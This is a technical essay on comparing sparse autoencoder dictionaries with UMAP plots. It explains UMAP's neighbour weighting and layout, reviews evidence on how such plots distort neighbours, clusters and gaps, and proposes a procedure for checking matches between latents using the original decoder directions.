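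Jedryszek and Crook found something similar in Pythia-70M when they added a penalty on large weights. The strictly shared fraction of surviving latents rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. With 40 active latents per token, the number of surviving latents fell from 16,384 to about 1,700. The number of shared latents therefore rose from under 330 to about 600, so the penalty did more than delete unmatched latents. They suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one.

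The effect of dictionary width differs between models. In a separate set of runs by Gerasimov and colleagues, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the share of unstable latents from 6 to 47 per cent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, but lowered it from 8 to 5 per cent at the same layer of GPT-2.

A dictionary can also be too small. When there are far fewer latents than features, different runs may learn different features, especially among the rare ones. Song and colleagues tested this with 80 latents and 800 true features in 20 dimensions. The average cosine was 0.74 with the true features and 0.62 between runs. But a random direction's best match among 800 others in 20 dimensions has a median absolute cosine of about 0.67, so the 0.74 is weak evidence that the SAEs recovered any true features. The lower agreement for rare latents in real SAEs is better support for the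 idea that small dictionaries learn different features in different runs.

If the basis is ambiguous, groups of latents should correspond even when single latents do not. One way to test this is to replace a latent with a weighted sum of latents from the other dictionary. Li did this in the vision encoders, and it recovered few of the failed matches. But this test can fail even when two dictionaries share exactly the same plane. In the three-direction example, with activation vectors spread evenly around the plane, the best fixed weighted sum of B's contributions leaves about 64 per cent of the squared contribution of a latent in A unexplained. This is because the two dictionaries divide the plane into different sectors, and fixed weights cannot move the boundaries. A fairer test would compare the combined contribution of all the latents in the subspace, which is identical for the two dictionaries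 in the example.

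## How UMAP draws two dictionaries on one plane

Groups of latents can correspond across two dictionaries even where few single latents match, and researchers often look for such groups in a plot. Decoder directions have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, which researchers usually reduce to two with UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), introduced by McInnes, Healy and Melville in *UMAP* (2018). UMAP first turns the directions into a graph of weighted links between near neighbours, then arranges that graph on a plane. Only the first stage uses the cosines between directions, and it discards much of the information in them.

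### From directions to links

To draw dictionaries A and B together, one puts all their decoder directions into a single list, $x_1, \dots, x_N$. UMAP works with any measure of distance. For directions the natural one is the cosine distance,

$$d(x_i, x_j) = 1 - \cos(x_i, x_j)$$

For each direction, UMAP finds the $k$ nearest others. It takes no account of which dictionary a direction belongs to, so all $k$ neighbours may come from the latent's own dictionary. Suppose a wide dictionary has 20 latents for base64 text that are closer to one another than to the single base64 latent of a small dictionary. With $k = 15$, none of the 20 has the small dictionary's latent on its list. They can be linked to it only if it has them on its own list. (The search for neighbours is also approximate. McInnes and colleagues consider it more than adequate for reducing dimensions, but it can miss a latent's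 true best match.)

The next step rescales the distances separately for each direction. Let $\rho_i$ be the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour, ignoring any at distance zero. The weight of the link from $x_i$ to a neighbour $x_j$ is

$$w_{i \to j} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d(x_i, x_j) - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

UMAP chooses the scale $\sigma_i$ so that the weights of the $k$ links sum to a fixed value:

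$$\sum_{j} w_{i \to j} = \log_2 k$$

With 15 neighbours, the weights sum to 3.91. The nearest neighbour has a weight of 1, because its distance minus $\rho_i$ is zero, and the other 14 weights sum to 2.91.

The two directions of a link usually have different weights, since each end has its own scale. UMAP merges them into one:

$$w_{ij} = w_{i \to j} + w_{j \to i} - w_{i \to j}\, w_{j \to i}$$

If the two weights are the probabilities of two independent events, the merged weight is the probability that at least one of them occurs. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.2 merge into 0.6.

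### From links to positions

UMAP then gives each direction a position $y_i$ on the plane and defines the strength of a link there as

$$v_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + a\,\lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^{2b}}$$

The aim is for the strengths on the plane to match the weights in the graph. The measure of mismatch is a cross-entropy, and UMAP tries to minimise the part of it that depends on the positions:

$$-\sum_{i<j} \Big( w_{ij} \log v_{ij} + (1 - w_{ij}) \log (1 - v_{ij}) \Big)$$

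The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. If $r$ is the distance between two points on the plane, the gradients of the two terms give these forces on $y_i$:

$$\text{attraction: } -\frac{2ab\,r^{2(b-1)}}{1 + a\,r^{2b}}\; w_{ij}\,(y_i - y_j)$$

$$\text{repulsion: } \frac{2b}{r^2\,(1 + a\,r^{2b})}\; (1 - w_{ij})\,(y_i - y_j)$$

Computing the repulsion between every pair would take too long, so UMAP uses random samples. It goes through the links repeatedly, using each with a probability equal to its weight. Each time it uses a link, it pulls the two ends together and pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen points. The steps gradually shrink to zero. Two runs on the same directions produce different plots because of the sampling.

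The number of neighbours, $k$, is one of the two settings that matter most. It sets the scale of the structure that UMAP tries to preserve. Small values keep fine detail but tend to break the graph into many separate pieces, while large values keep broad structure and average out the detail. In a joint plot, a larger $k$ also makes it more likely that a latent's counterpart is among its neighbours, even when the latent has many close relatives in its own dictionary.

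The other setting, the minimum distance, affects only the second stage. UMAP fits $a$ and $b$ so that $v_{ij}$ stays close to 1 up to this distance and falls off roughly exponentially beyond it. A small value lets points pack tightly, and a larger one spreads them out so readers can tell them apart. McInnes and colleagues call it an essentially aesthetic parameter. Gaps on the plot smaller than the minimum distance mean very little.

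### A cosine of 0.30 can count as much as 0.99

The rescaling has an awkward consequence for matching. Take three latents, with $k = 4$ to keep the numbers small, so that each latent's weights must sum to 2:

| Latent | Cosines with its four nearest neighbours | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.99, 0.79, 0.69, 0.59 | 1, 0.47, 0.32, 0.22 |
| Q | 0.30, 0.28, 0.27, 0.26 | 1, 0.47, 0.32, 0.22 |
| R | 0.99, 0.30, 0.29, 0.28 | 1, 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 |

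P and Q have the same weights, even though P has a nearly identical partner and Q has nothing close to it. For P, the distances are 0.01, 0.21, 0.31 and 0.41, and subtracting the smallest leaves 0, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. For Q, the same subtraction leaves 0, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. These are ten times smaller, but the scale $\sigma$ is also ten times smaller (0.026 instead of 0.26), so the difference cancels. Adding a constant to all of a latent's distances, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves its weights unchanged.

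R has one excellent match and three neighbours that are barely related to it. Because the weights must sum to 2, those three still get a weight of about a third each. With 15 neighbours and only one good match, the other 14 would get about 0.21 each. The weights therefore cannot show that a latent has exactly one match.

Merging does not correct for this. Suppose Q's nearest neighbour is a latent in a crowded region whose own neighbours all have cosines above 0.9 with it. Q is not among that latent's neighbours, so the weight from the latent to Q is 0, but the merged weight is $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$, as it is whenever the weight in either direction is 1. The layout stage uses only the merged weights, so at any given distance on the plane it pulls Q towards this neighbour as strongly as it pulls P towards its near-copy. A random vector added to the input would also get a full-strength link.

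Because $\rho_i$ is the smallest nonzero distance from a latent to its neighbours, a latent with an exact copy in the other dictionary has its $\rho_i$ set by the next nearest neighbour. The copy and that neighbour then both get a weight of 1, even if the neighbour has a cosine of only 0.4 with the latent.

McInnes and colleagues rescale distances this way because they assume that the data lie evenly on a curved surface. A wide gap between neighbours then means that the local measure of distance needs adjusting, not that the points are unrelated. They also assume that every point connects to some other point, so the nearest neighbour always gets full weight. Both assumptions are reasonable for plotting a single dataset without stray points, but in a comparison of dictionaries, the question is often whether a latent has any close counterpart.

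To remedy this, one can colour each point by its maximum cosine with the other dictionary, or remove latents whose maximum cosine is below a chosen threshold before drawing the plot.

### Maps of whole dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues mapped three dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents, all for the same one-layer model, by applying UMAP to all 20,992 decoder directions together. The latents for base64 and for Arabic script formed clusters, as did many others specific to one context. They concluded that similar latents have small angles between their directions.

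This led them to conjecture more broadly that a dictionary of unlimited size would contain an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary represents the same features with fewer, less specific latents. The directions in a cluster would be close because the features have similar effects. For example, several features that respond to full stops in different contexts might all predict a space followed by a capital letter. If this is right, dictionary size matters less than it seems to, because a small dictionary is a usable summary of a large one.

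The map supports only part of this reasoning. It is good evidence that base64 latents from different dictionaries are among one another's nearest neighbours, but not that the angles between them are small, since UMAP could draw latents with cosines near 0.3 just as close together. Checking the angles requires computing the cosines. The largest dictionary also supplies 78 per cent of the points, so most of a latent's neighbours will usually come from it. This suits a study of splitting, but it makes the map a poor guide to matches between the two smaller dictionaries.

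Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, used joint maps to compare ordinary SAEs with end-to-end ones. To train the end-to-end SAEs, they put the reconstruction back into GPT-2 Small, ran the later layers, and penalised changes in the model's output instead of the reconstruction error. For the version they mapped, they also penalised changes in the activation vectors of later layers. At layer 6, this SAE had about 15,000 live latents and the ordinary one about 26,000, and their reconstructions worsened the model's predictions by similar amounts.

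Braun and colleagues do not report the distance or the settings they used for UMAP. The two sets of directions overlapped over much of the map, but some regions belonged almost entirely to one SAE. The researchers read the latents in seven regions:

| What the latents respond to | End-to-end SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Late positions in the text | 18 | 91 |
| Mostly the marker between documents | 48 | 2 |
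| "by" and "from" | 20 | 31 |
| "at" | 11 | 19 |
| Places where a word such as "However" may follow | 3 | 67 |
| Mostly the same, elsewhere on the map | 19 | 8 |
| Various specific words and phrases | 41 | 71 |

They suggest that the ordinary SAE splits features more. Its latents for "by" distinguish phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", while those of the end-to-end SAE respond to "by" or "from" in many different contexts. The counts alone do not support this, because the ordinary SAE has about 1.7 times as many live latents overall and about 1.6 to 1.7 times as many in the regions for "by" and "from", for "at", and for specific words. Better evidence is that the average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary was 0.04 higher in the ordinary SAE.

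A gap on the map is weak evidence that a dictionary lacks a feature. For example, words such as "However" have two regions. In one, the end-to-end SAE has 3 latents and the other SAE has 67, so the end-to-end SAE seems to nearly lack such latents. In the second region, however, it has 19 and the other SAE has 8. Braun and colleagues could not tell from the latents what separated the regions. They also caution that the end-to-end SAE may have more latents for late positions elsewhere on the map.

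In Braun and colleagues' map of layer 10, one region held 593 latents from the ordinary SAE and only 2 from the end-to-end SAE. These latents had no common meaning. The researchers then coloured the map by each direction's cosine with the first principal component, the direction along which activation vectors vary most, and found that these latents all pointed partly away from it. This component is extremely large at the first token of a text, and the end-to-end SAE reconstructs it well there (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly at later tokens (0.262).

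To find out whether the model uses the component at those later tokens, they replaced its value there with the value from another text. The output barely changed, and replacing any other of the first 30 principal components changed it more. The ordinary SAE had therefore used hundreds of latents to avoid errors along a direction that hardly affects the output. UMAP helped find the group, and cosines and this intervention explained it.

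### Maps of one neighbourhood

Maps of whole dictionaries become crowded as dictionaries grow. In *Scaling Monosemanticity: Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They mapped only the neighbourhoods of chosen latents. According to a summary of the same title, they selected neighbours by cosine similarity, then drew them with a two-dimensional UMAP.

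Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reports that the neighbours of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge include latents for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and the film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco. The neighbours of a latent for inner conflict include latents for relationship breakups, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22". Anthropic concludes that the model's organisation of concepts corresponds at least somewhat to human ideas of similarity. UMAP only arranges the latents that the cosine ranking selects, so the support for this conclusion comes from the ranking.

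*Llama Scope* (2024) uses the same approach to compare three SAEs for layer 15 of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. It starts from a latent for historical events that harmed many people, taken from a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents. The map shows the 6 latents closest to it by decoder cosine in that SAE, the 6 closest in a ReLU SAE of the same size, and the 24 closest in a TopK SAE four times as wide. All 36 concern wars, pandemics, disasters or similar events, and several latents for large wars appear in one corner.

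Selecting the latents by cosine first shows how close they are before UMAP discards that information. The lowest cosine between any two of the 36 was 0.28, while the highest among 32,768 random directions in the same 4,096 dimensions was 0.09. The selected latents are therefore related by more than chance, although *Llama Scope* acknowledges there is no principled threshold for calling two latents neighbours.

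One of the paper's two conclusions from the map is that TopK and ReLU SAEs learn similar latents, because their points are intermixed. But the latents selected were the six in each SAE closest to the same starting point, so some mixing was likely whatever the rest of the dictionaries look like. A comparison of all the latents is more convincing. The maximum cosines between the two SAEs were well above those between random dictionaries of the same size.

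The other conclusion is that wider SAEs learn new features. The widest SAE has a latent that is active only on Brexit, while the most similar latent in the smaller SAEs is for historical movements in general. The map shows only 12 of the 65,536 latents in the two smaller SAEs, and those 12 were the closest to the starting latent rather than to the Brexit latent. Only a search of the full dictionaries can establish that the Brexit latent has no closer counterpart.

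The arrangement is also less reliable with so few points. McInnes and colleagues warn that UMAP's approximations can give poor results for fewer than about 500 points. With 15 neighbours, each of the 36 latents would be linked to nearly half of the others, so UMAP could capture little local structure.

### Changing the distance

UMAP can use a similarity measure designed for a particular question, and its output doesn't have to be two-dimensional. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, used it to reduce the singular vectors of a decoder matrix to one dimension so that they could reorder the vectors and look for blocks of related ones.

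Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, wanted latents for the same shape at different angles to appear together. A crosscoder is a variant of an SAE that reconstructs several sets of activations at once. Gorton trained one on an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, to reconstruct the layer's activations for 32 rotated and mirrored versions of each image. Each decoder direction therefore has 32 blocks, one for each version. Rotating or mirroring the image corresponds to a rearrangement $g$ of the blocks, and the similarity of two latents is their highest cosine under any rearrangement:

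$$S_{ij} = \max_{g}\, \cos\big(f_i,\, g(f_j)\big)$$

Two curve detectors that differ only by a quarter turn thus count as the same, although their ordinary cosine may be low. Gorton used these similarities to build a four-dimensional UMAP, then reduced it to two dimensions with a second UMAP based on cosine. The clusters largely matched feature families that earlier researchers had proposed for this layer, such as curves and corners. The families were less distinct in a similar map of an ordinary SAE. Each map shows one dictionary, so comparing the dictionaries means comparing two separate plots.

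The second UMAP compares the first one's output points by cosine, which depends on where the origin is. The first UMAP's objective depends only on the distances between those points, so shifting them all together doesn't affect it. Points at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ have a cosine of −1, but moving both 10 units to the right puts them at $(11, 0)$ and $(9, 0)$, where their cosine is 1. Ordinary distance would have avoided this problem. Gorton chose cosine because it preserves structure well in high-dimensional spaces, which is a better argument for using it on the original directions than on four coordinates produced by UMAP.

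It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the crosscoder. The map of the ordinary SAE used plain cosine in both steps, so curve detectors at different angles would not be expected to appear together. Gorton describes an earlier method that would allow a fairer comparison, but does not report its results. That method records the activations of an ordinary SAE's latents on the rotated and mirrored images and rearranges those lists instead.

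## What clusters in a UMAP plot do and do not show

People who look at a joint UMAP plot of two dictionaries tend to conclude that nearby latents correspond, that a cluster is a family of related features, that the gap between clusters measures how different they are, and that an isolated group of latents from one dictionary represents features that only that dictionary has found. Most of the evidence on whether these conclusions are justified comes from biology, where UMAP plots of gene activity in single cells are common and their value is disputed.

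### Latents close together

UMAP aims to keep near neighbours close together, but it only partly succeeds. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after reducing several datasets to two dimensions. The average Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard overlap) between the two sets of neighbours was consistently above 0.7, both for UMAP and for t-SNE, an older method of the same kind. At that distance, fewer than half of a cell's neighbours on the plot are true neighbours. Biologists usually compress the data to a few dozen dimensions before applying UMAP, but this explains little of the loss. The average Jaccard distance between the compressed data and the plot was above 0.8, so at most a third of a cell's neighbours in the compressed data remained neighbours on the plot.

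Some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose a general latent has the direction $(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{6}$, and a wider dictionary replaces it with six latents, one along each axis. The general latent has a cosine of 0.41 with each of the six. If a two-dimensional plot places all six within a distance $r$ of the general latent, at least two of them will look like neighbours despite being perpendicular, because a circle of radius $r$ cannot hold six points that are all more than $r$ apart.

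Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that, for the vast majority of possible neighbour graphs, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours closer than other points grows with the logarithm of the number of points. The same is typically true of graphs with clear clusters. The graph of a real dictionary may need fewer dimensions than most, but the result gives no reason to expect two to be enough.

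UMAP also largely discards the order of the neighbours. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, showed that repelling a point from only a few random others at each step weakens the repulsion so much that UMAP does not minimise its published objective. For a link of weight $w_{ij}$, the ideal strength on the plane becomes

$$v^*_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij} + \dfrac{m\,(D_i + D_j)}{2N}}$$

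where $m$ is the number of random points (five by default), $N$ is the number of latents, and $D_i$ is the total weight of latent $i$'s links. In a joint plot of 512 and 16,384 latents with 15 neighbours each, the second term in the denominator is only about 0.001. A link of weight 1 then has an ideal strength of 0.999, and a link of weight 0.2 has 0.994. UMAP therefore aims to put a latent's near-copy and its much more distant relatives almost equally close to it.

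Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on worm cells by inverting the weights, so that each cell's 30th neighbour counted for more than its nearest. The plot looked much the same, if anything slightly better. The weak repulsion does seem useful, since *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) reports that minimising the published objective in full pushes points too far apart.

Closeness on a plot is therefore a reason to compare two latents, but it isn't evidence that they match. With the original directions, it is quick to compute their cosine and check whether each is the other's nearest partner.

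### Clusters and families

*UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) proves that UMAP approximately performs spectral clustering, a method that splits a graph into groups with few links between them. A cluster is therefore some evidence that its latents are mostly one another's nearest neighbours, but it does not show how similar they are.

One can shrink every cosine in a dictionary tenfold without changing its UMAP plot. The method is to multiply each direction by $\sqrt{0.1}$, then restore its length by adding a component along a new dimension that no other latent uses. A cluster with cosines of 0.9 inside and 0.1 to its surroundings then has cosines of 0.09 and 0.01. Each cosine distance $d$ becomes $0.1\,d + 0.9$, and the link weights don't depend on the scaling or the constant, so UMAP builds the same graph (unless some latents were exact copies). The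 plot shows the same clusters even though no two latents in the new dictionary have similar directions.

A tight cluster is no better evidence of high cosines. Damrich and Hamprecht ran UMAP on 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat, two-dimensional ring and used the original positions as the starting layout. UMAP still squeezed the ring almost to a line. This result had a loss of about 70,000 under UMAP's published objective, while scattering the points completely would have given a lower loss of about 63,000.

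UMAP can also break up a connected shape. In *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization*, UMAP separated connected parts of a three-dimensional mammoth model into false clusters. *The Theory behind UMAP?* (2026) points out that McInnes and colleagues offer no formal theorem for the claim that UMAP preserves the shape of the surface the data come from.

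False clusters are a particular risk when all the points are about equally far apart. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, took 200 equidistant points and deliberately changed the squared distances by no more than about 1 per cent. Different changes of this size gave very different UMAP plots. Most pairs of decoder directions are nearly perpendicular, so these directions are also about equally far apart. In 768 dimensions, the squared distances between random directions vary by about 4 per cent, although not in a deliberate pattern.

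A UMAP plot can also miss a family that exists. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied UMAP with cosine distance to SAEs for two models of single-cell data and got clouds with no structure. Linking latents that were active together did produce groups, which could be drawn as a graph. The paper attributes the structureless plots to the near-perpendicular directions, citing a mean cosine of 0.0007, but that average does not rule out clusters. A dictionary of 1,000 equal-sized clusters, with cosines of 0.7 within each cluster and zero between clusters, would have about the same mean.

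Checking a cluster means looking for it in the original space. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) did this for an SAE trained on Mistral-7B, an open language model. It linked every pair of decoder directions with a cosine of at least 0.5 and treated each connected group as a cluster. For clusters of more than three latents, it then counted the dimensions needed to capture 80 per cent of the variation. The median cluster had 1.67 times as many latents as dimensions. Spectral clustering of a GPT-2 SAE gave a ratio of 2.18. Both ratios describe the directions, so they do not depend on how a plot arranges them.

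Clustering the plotted points can give groups that are harder to interpret than those found without UMAP. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) grouped internal vectors from a neural network that processes radio signals. Clustering after UMAP gave 1,176 groups with no clear physical meaning. Clustering without UMAP gave 139 groups that were easier to interpret, though they covered 19,000 samples, compared with 24,000 after UMAP.

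### Theorems about t-SNE

The strongest theoretical results on exaggerated clusters are about t-SNE, and they do not automatically apply to UMAP. Adding the same constant to every squared distance does not change the links that t-SNE computes from those distances. Bergam and colleagues use this to prove that any t-SNE plot with clear clusters could also have come from data whose clusters are arbitrarily weak.

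They measure the strength of a cluster with the silhouette score. If $a$ is a point's average distance to its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the score is

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Suppose points are 1 apart within clusters and 3 apart between them, which gives a score of 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44, which lowers the score to 0.04 but leaves the t-SNE plot unchanged.

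Bergam and colleagues tested UMAP in experiments but did not prove a theorem about it. When they weakened the clusters in a set of single-cell data this way, UMAP still showed similar clusters, but in different positions. One extra point at the mean of the data affected UMAP less than t-SNE, but adding several could still change UMAP's clusters considerably. The shrunken dictionary above is an exact version of the problem for UMAP with cosine distance, because the squared distance between two unit vectors is twice their cosine distance.

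Bergam and colleagues also prove that t-SNE cannot show a point as an extreme outlier, however far it is from the rest of the data. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of whom were committing fraud, t-SNE mixed the fraudsters in with the other users, while a plot of the first two principal components mostly separated them. A t-SNE plot of two dictionaries could likewise hide latents in one dictionary that have no counterpart in the other.

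Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, trace two other errors to the way a point's position on these plots can jump as the input moves steadily from one cluster to another. t-SNE tends to assign points from an overlap to one side or the other, which makes two mixed groups look cleanly separated. It also broke smooth data into small false clusters when set to consider very few neighbours. The researchers worked mainly with t-SNE but report similar patterns in related methods. In a dictionary, a latent for "blue square" that lies between "blue" and "square" might appear to belong to only one of them.

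### Gaps between clusters

The width of the gap between clusters is the least reliable part of a UMAP plot. UMAP assigns a link weight of zero to any two latents that are not neighbours, whether their cosine is 0.2 or −0.9, so its objective does not distinguish these cases.

A two-dimensional plot also cannot preserve all the distances between decoder directions. Perpendicular directions all have a cosine distance of 1 from one another, but at most three points in a plane can be equally far apart. With 10,000 perpendicular directions, the longest distance between points on the plot must be at least 100 times the shortest.

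Chari and Pachter measured this kind of distortion in mouse embryo cells. They looked for groups of three to eight cells in which all the cells were about the same distance from one another. This distance was small in some groups and large in others, but both kinds of group were spread out in the same patterns on the UMAP plot. The ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within groups rose 4-fold to 200-fold on the plot. In several datasets, they also ranked cell types by their distance from one another. The rankings on the plots had a correlation of 0.4 or less with those in the original data, and some were reversed.

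The broad layout of a UMAP plot depends heavily on where the points start. UMAP normally starts from Laplacian eigenmaps, a layout computed from the whole neighbour graph. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, Kobak and Linderman (2021) used random starting positions instead. With 7,000 points on a slightly noisy circle, UMAP produced a tangled web with several tears from the random start and a much better circle from the usual one.

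They repeated the test on three large cell datasets, published by Samusik, Wong and Han and their co-workers. The table shows two correlations for UMAP. The first is between distances in the original data and distances on the plot. The second is between the coordinates of the same cells in two plots, one of the full data and one of a random subsample.

| Dataset | Distances, usual start | Distances, random start | Coordinates, usual start | Coordinates, random start |
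|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samusik | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Wong | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Han | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.22 |

t-SNE showed the same pattern. Its distance correlations were 0.28 to 0.66 when it started from the principal components and 0.18 to 0.36 when it started at random. Kobak and Linderman conclude that UMAP's reputation for preserving broad structure better than t-SNE came from its starting layout, not from its optimisation. A principal-component start may not be enough for UMAP, however. In examples from *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025), UMAP kept the broad structure when it started from a layout based on the graph but lost it when it started from the principal components.

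Even with the usual initialization, a distance correlation of 0.3 to 0.7 is too low to support conclusions about individual gaps between clusters. Averaging the cosines between the members of two clusters is a better way to find out how different the clusters are.

### Islands from one dictionary

When two dictionaries differ in size, a plot can look separated even if they are perfectly mixed. In a joint plot of dictionaries with 512 and 16,384 latents, only about 3 per cent of the points come from the small dictionary. If the two were perfectly mixed, an average of 0.45 of each latent's 15 neighbours would come from the small dictionary, and 63 per cent of latents would have no neighbours from it.

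Islands that contain only latents from the larger dictionary are therefore common by chance. Under perfect mixing, an island of 20 latents has a 54 per cent chance of containing none from the small dictionary. For an island of 100, the chance is still about 5 per cent, and a plot may have many islands of that size. By contrast, the chance that all the latents in an island of five come from the small dictionary is about 1 in 40 million.

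A mixing score can correct for differences in dictionary size. Each latent's score is the share of its neighbours that come from the other dictionary, divided by that dictionary's share of all the other latents. A score of 1 means perfect mixing. Shuffling the dictionary labels among the points many times and recomputing the average score each time gives the range to expect by chance.

However, a score near 1 does not mean that the dictionaries match. Two dictionaries of random directions mix perfectly, although no latent in one has a counterpart in the other. Feature splitting can also lower the score, so a low score does not mean that the larger dictionary found something new. The small dictionary's single base64 latent is missing from the neighbour lists of the larger dictionary's 20 because they are closer to one another, but each could still have a cosine of 0.72 with it, above the usual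 0.7 threshold. If the single latent also has 15 closer neighbours elsewhere, nothing links it to the 20, and they can form a separate island.

The mixing score should also be calculated from the original directions, because UMAP can change how mixed two datasets appear. Chari and Pachter combined mouse embryo cells grown inside and outside the uterus. With one way of scaling the data, the two sets were well mixed, but UMAP made them look more separate. With another, some cells had no neighbours from the other set, but UMAP made them look well mixed. They also compared two methods of merging pancreas data. Both mixed the cells to a similar degree, but only one looked successful in the UMAP plots.

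One can test whether an island is new by computing the maximum cosine similarity between each of its latents and those in the other dictionary. High values rule out a new direction, but low values are inconclusive because several latents in the other dictionary may together cover the same information. The stitching test of Leask and colleagues can reveal such overlap.

### The case for using the plots

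Chari and Pachter consider two-dimensional plots counter-productive even for exploring data. They built a method that forces data into any chosen shape, such as an elephant, and found that it did about as well as UMAP and t-SNE on two measures of distance. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but argue that the measures don't capture what the plots are for.

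They predicted each cell's type from the types of its neighbours on the plot. In all three datasets, the predictions were over 90 per cent accurate for UMAP and t-SNE, compared with under 62 per cent for the elephant and for a plot of two principal components. UMAP and t-SNE kept between 15 and 40 per cent of a cell's ten true neighbours among its ten nearest on the plot, while the other two plots kept under 5 per cent. The cell types came from earlier clustering, which could have favoured UMAP and t-SNE, but a simulated dataset with known types led to the same conclusions.

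The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Lause and colleagues accept that the plots distort distances, advise against using them for further measurements, and want researchers to confirm any finding in the original data. They defend the plots as a source of hypotheses.

I think this defence holds for browsing a dictionary but not for matching latents between dictionaries. To browse, a reader needs the area around a base64 latent to contain mostly base64 latents, which is similar to having the right cell type. Bricken and colleagues use UMAP this way in an interactive map of 4,096 latents from one dictionary and 512 from another. Matching requires finding one particular latent. If latents behave like cells and a latent's counterpart is no more likely to stay close to it in the plot than an average neighbour, the counterpart would be among the ten nearest points less than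 half the time.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, describes its UMAP plots of decoder directions as mainly exploratory. It compares separate plots for models trained on different data. Positions in one plot don't correspond to positions in another, so comparing them can suggest differences in grouping but cannot be used to match individual latents across models.

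### A checking procedure

These checks need only the decoder directions and the plot's settings. They apply to dictionaries that share a space.

1. **Measure how many neighbours survive.** Find each latent's 15 nearest neighbours by cosine and its 15 nearest points on the plot, and record the share that appear in both. For 16,896 latents, the share expected by chance is about 0.1 per cent, so even a poor plot will be well above it. Colouring the points by this share shows which regions are least reliable.

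2. **Test the mixing.** Compute the mixing score from the original directions and compare it with the scores for shuffled labels. With thousands of latents, even a small departure from perfect mixing will stand out from the shuffled scores, so report its size as well. Two SAEs that differ only in their seed give a more realistic baseline for dictionaries of equal width.

3. **Find the clusters without the plot.** Cluster the original directions and colour the points by the result. If one group appears in several pieces, count the links between them in the neighbour graph. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) uses a similar check to separate two causes of a broken cluster. Few links mean the split is already in the graph, while many links mean it arose when UMAP arranged the points.

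4. **Repeat the plot with different settings.** Change the random seed, the starting layout and the number of neighbours. Agreement between runs with the same settings is weak evidence, because *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) found that UMAP with random starting positions gave consistently poor results. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any pattern that did not appear every time. This is strict, and for dictionaries it may remove small families that only a low setting can show.

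5. **Plot random directions.** Draw as many random vectors as there are latents, with the same covariance as the real directions, and run UMAP with the same settings. Any islands or filaments in this plot show what the method can produce without families of features.

6. **Colour the points by maximum cosine.** Start the colour scale at the level expected by chance. Latents from different dictionaries that lie side by side with values near 0.2 are not counterparts, while an island with values near 0.9 has counterparts that UMAP has drawn elsewhere.
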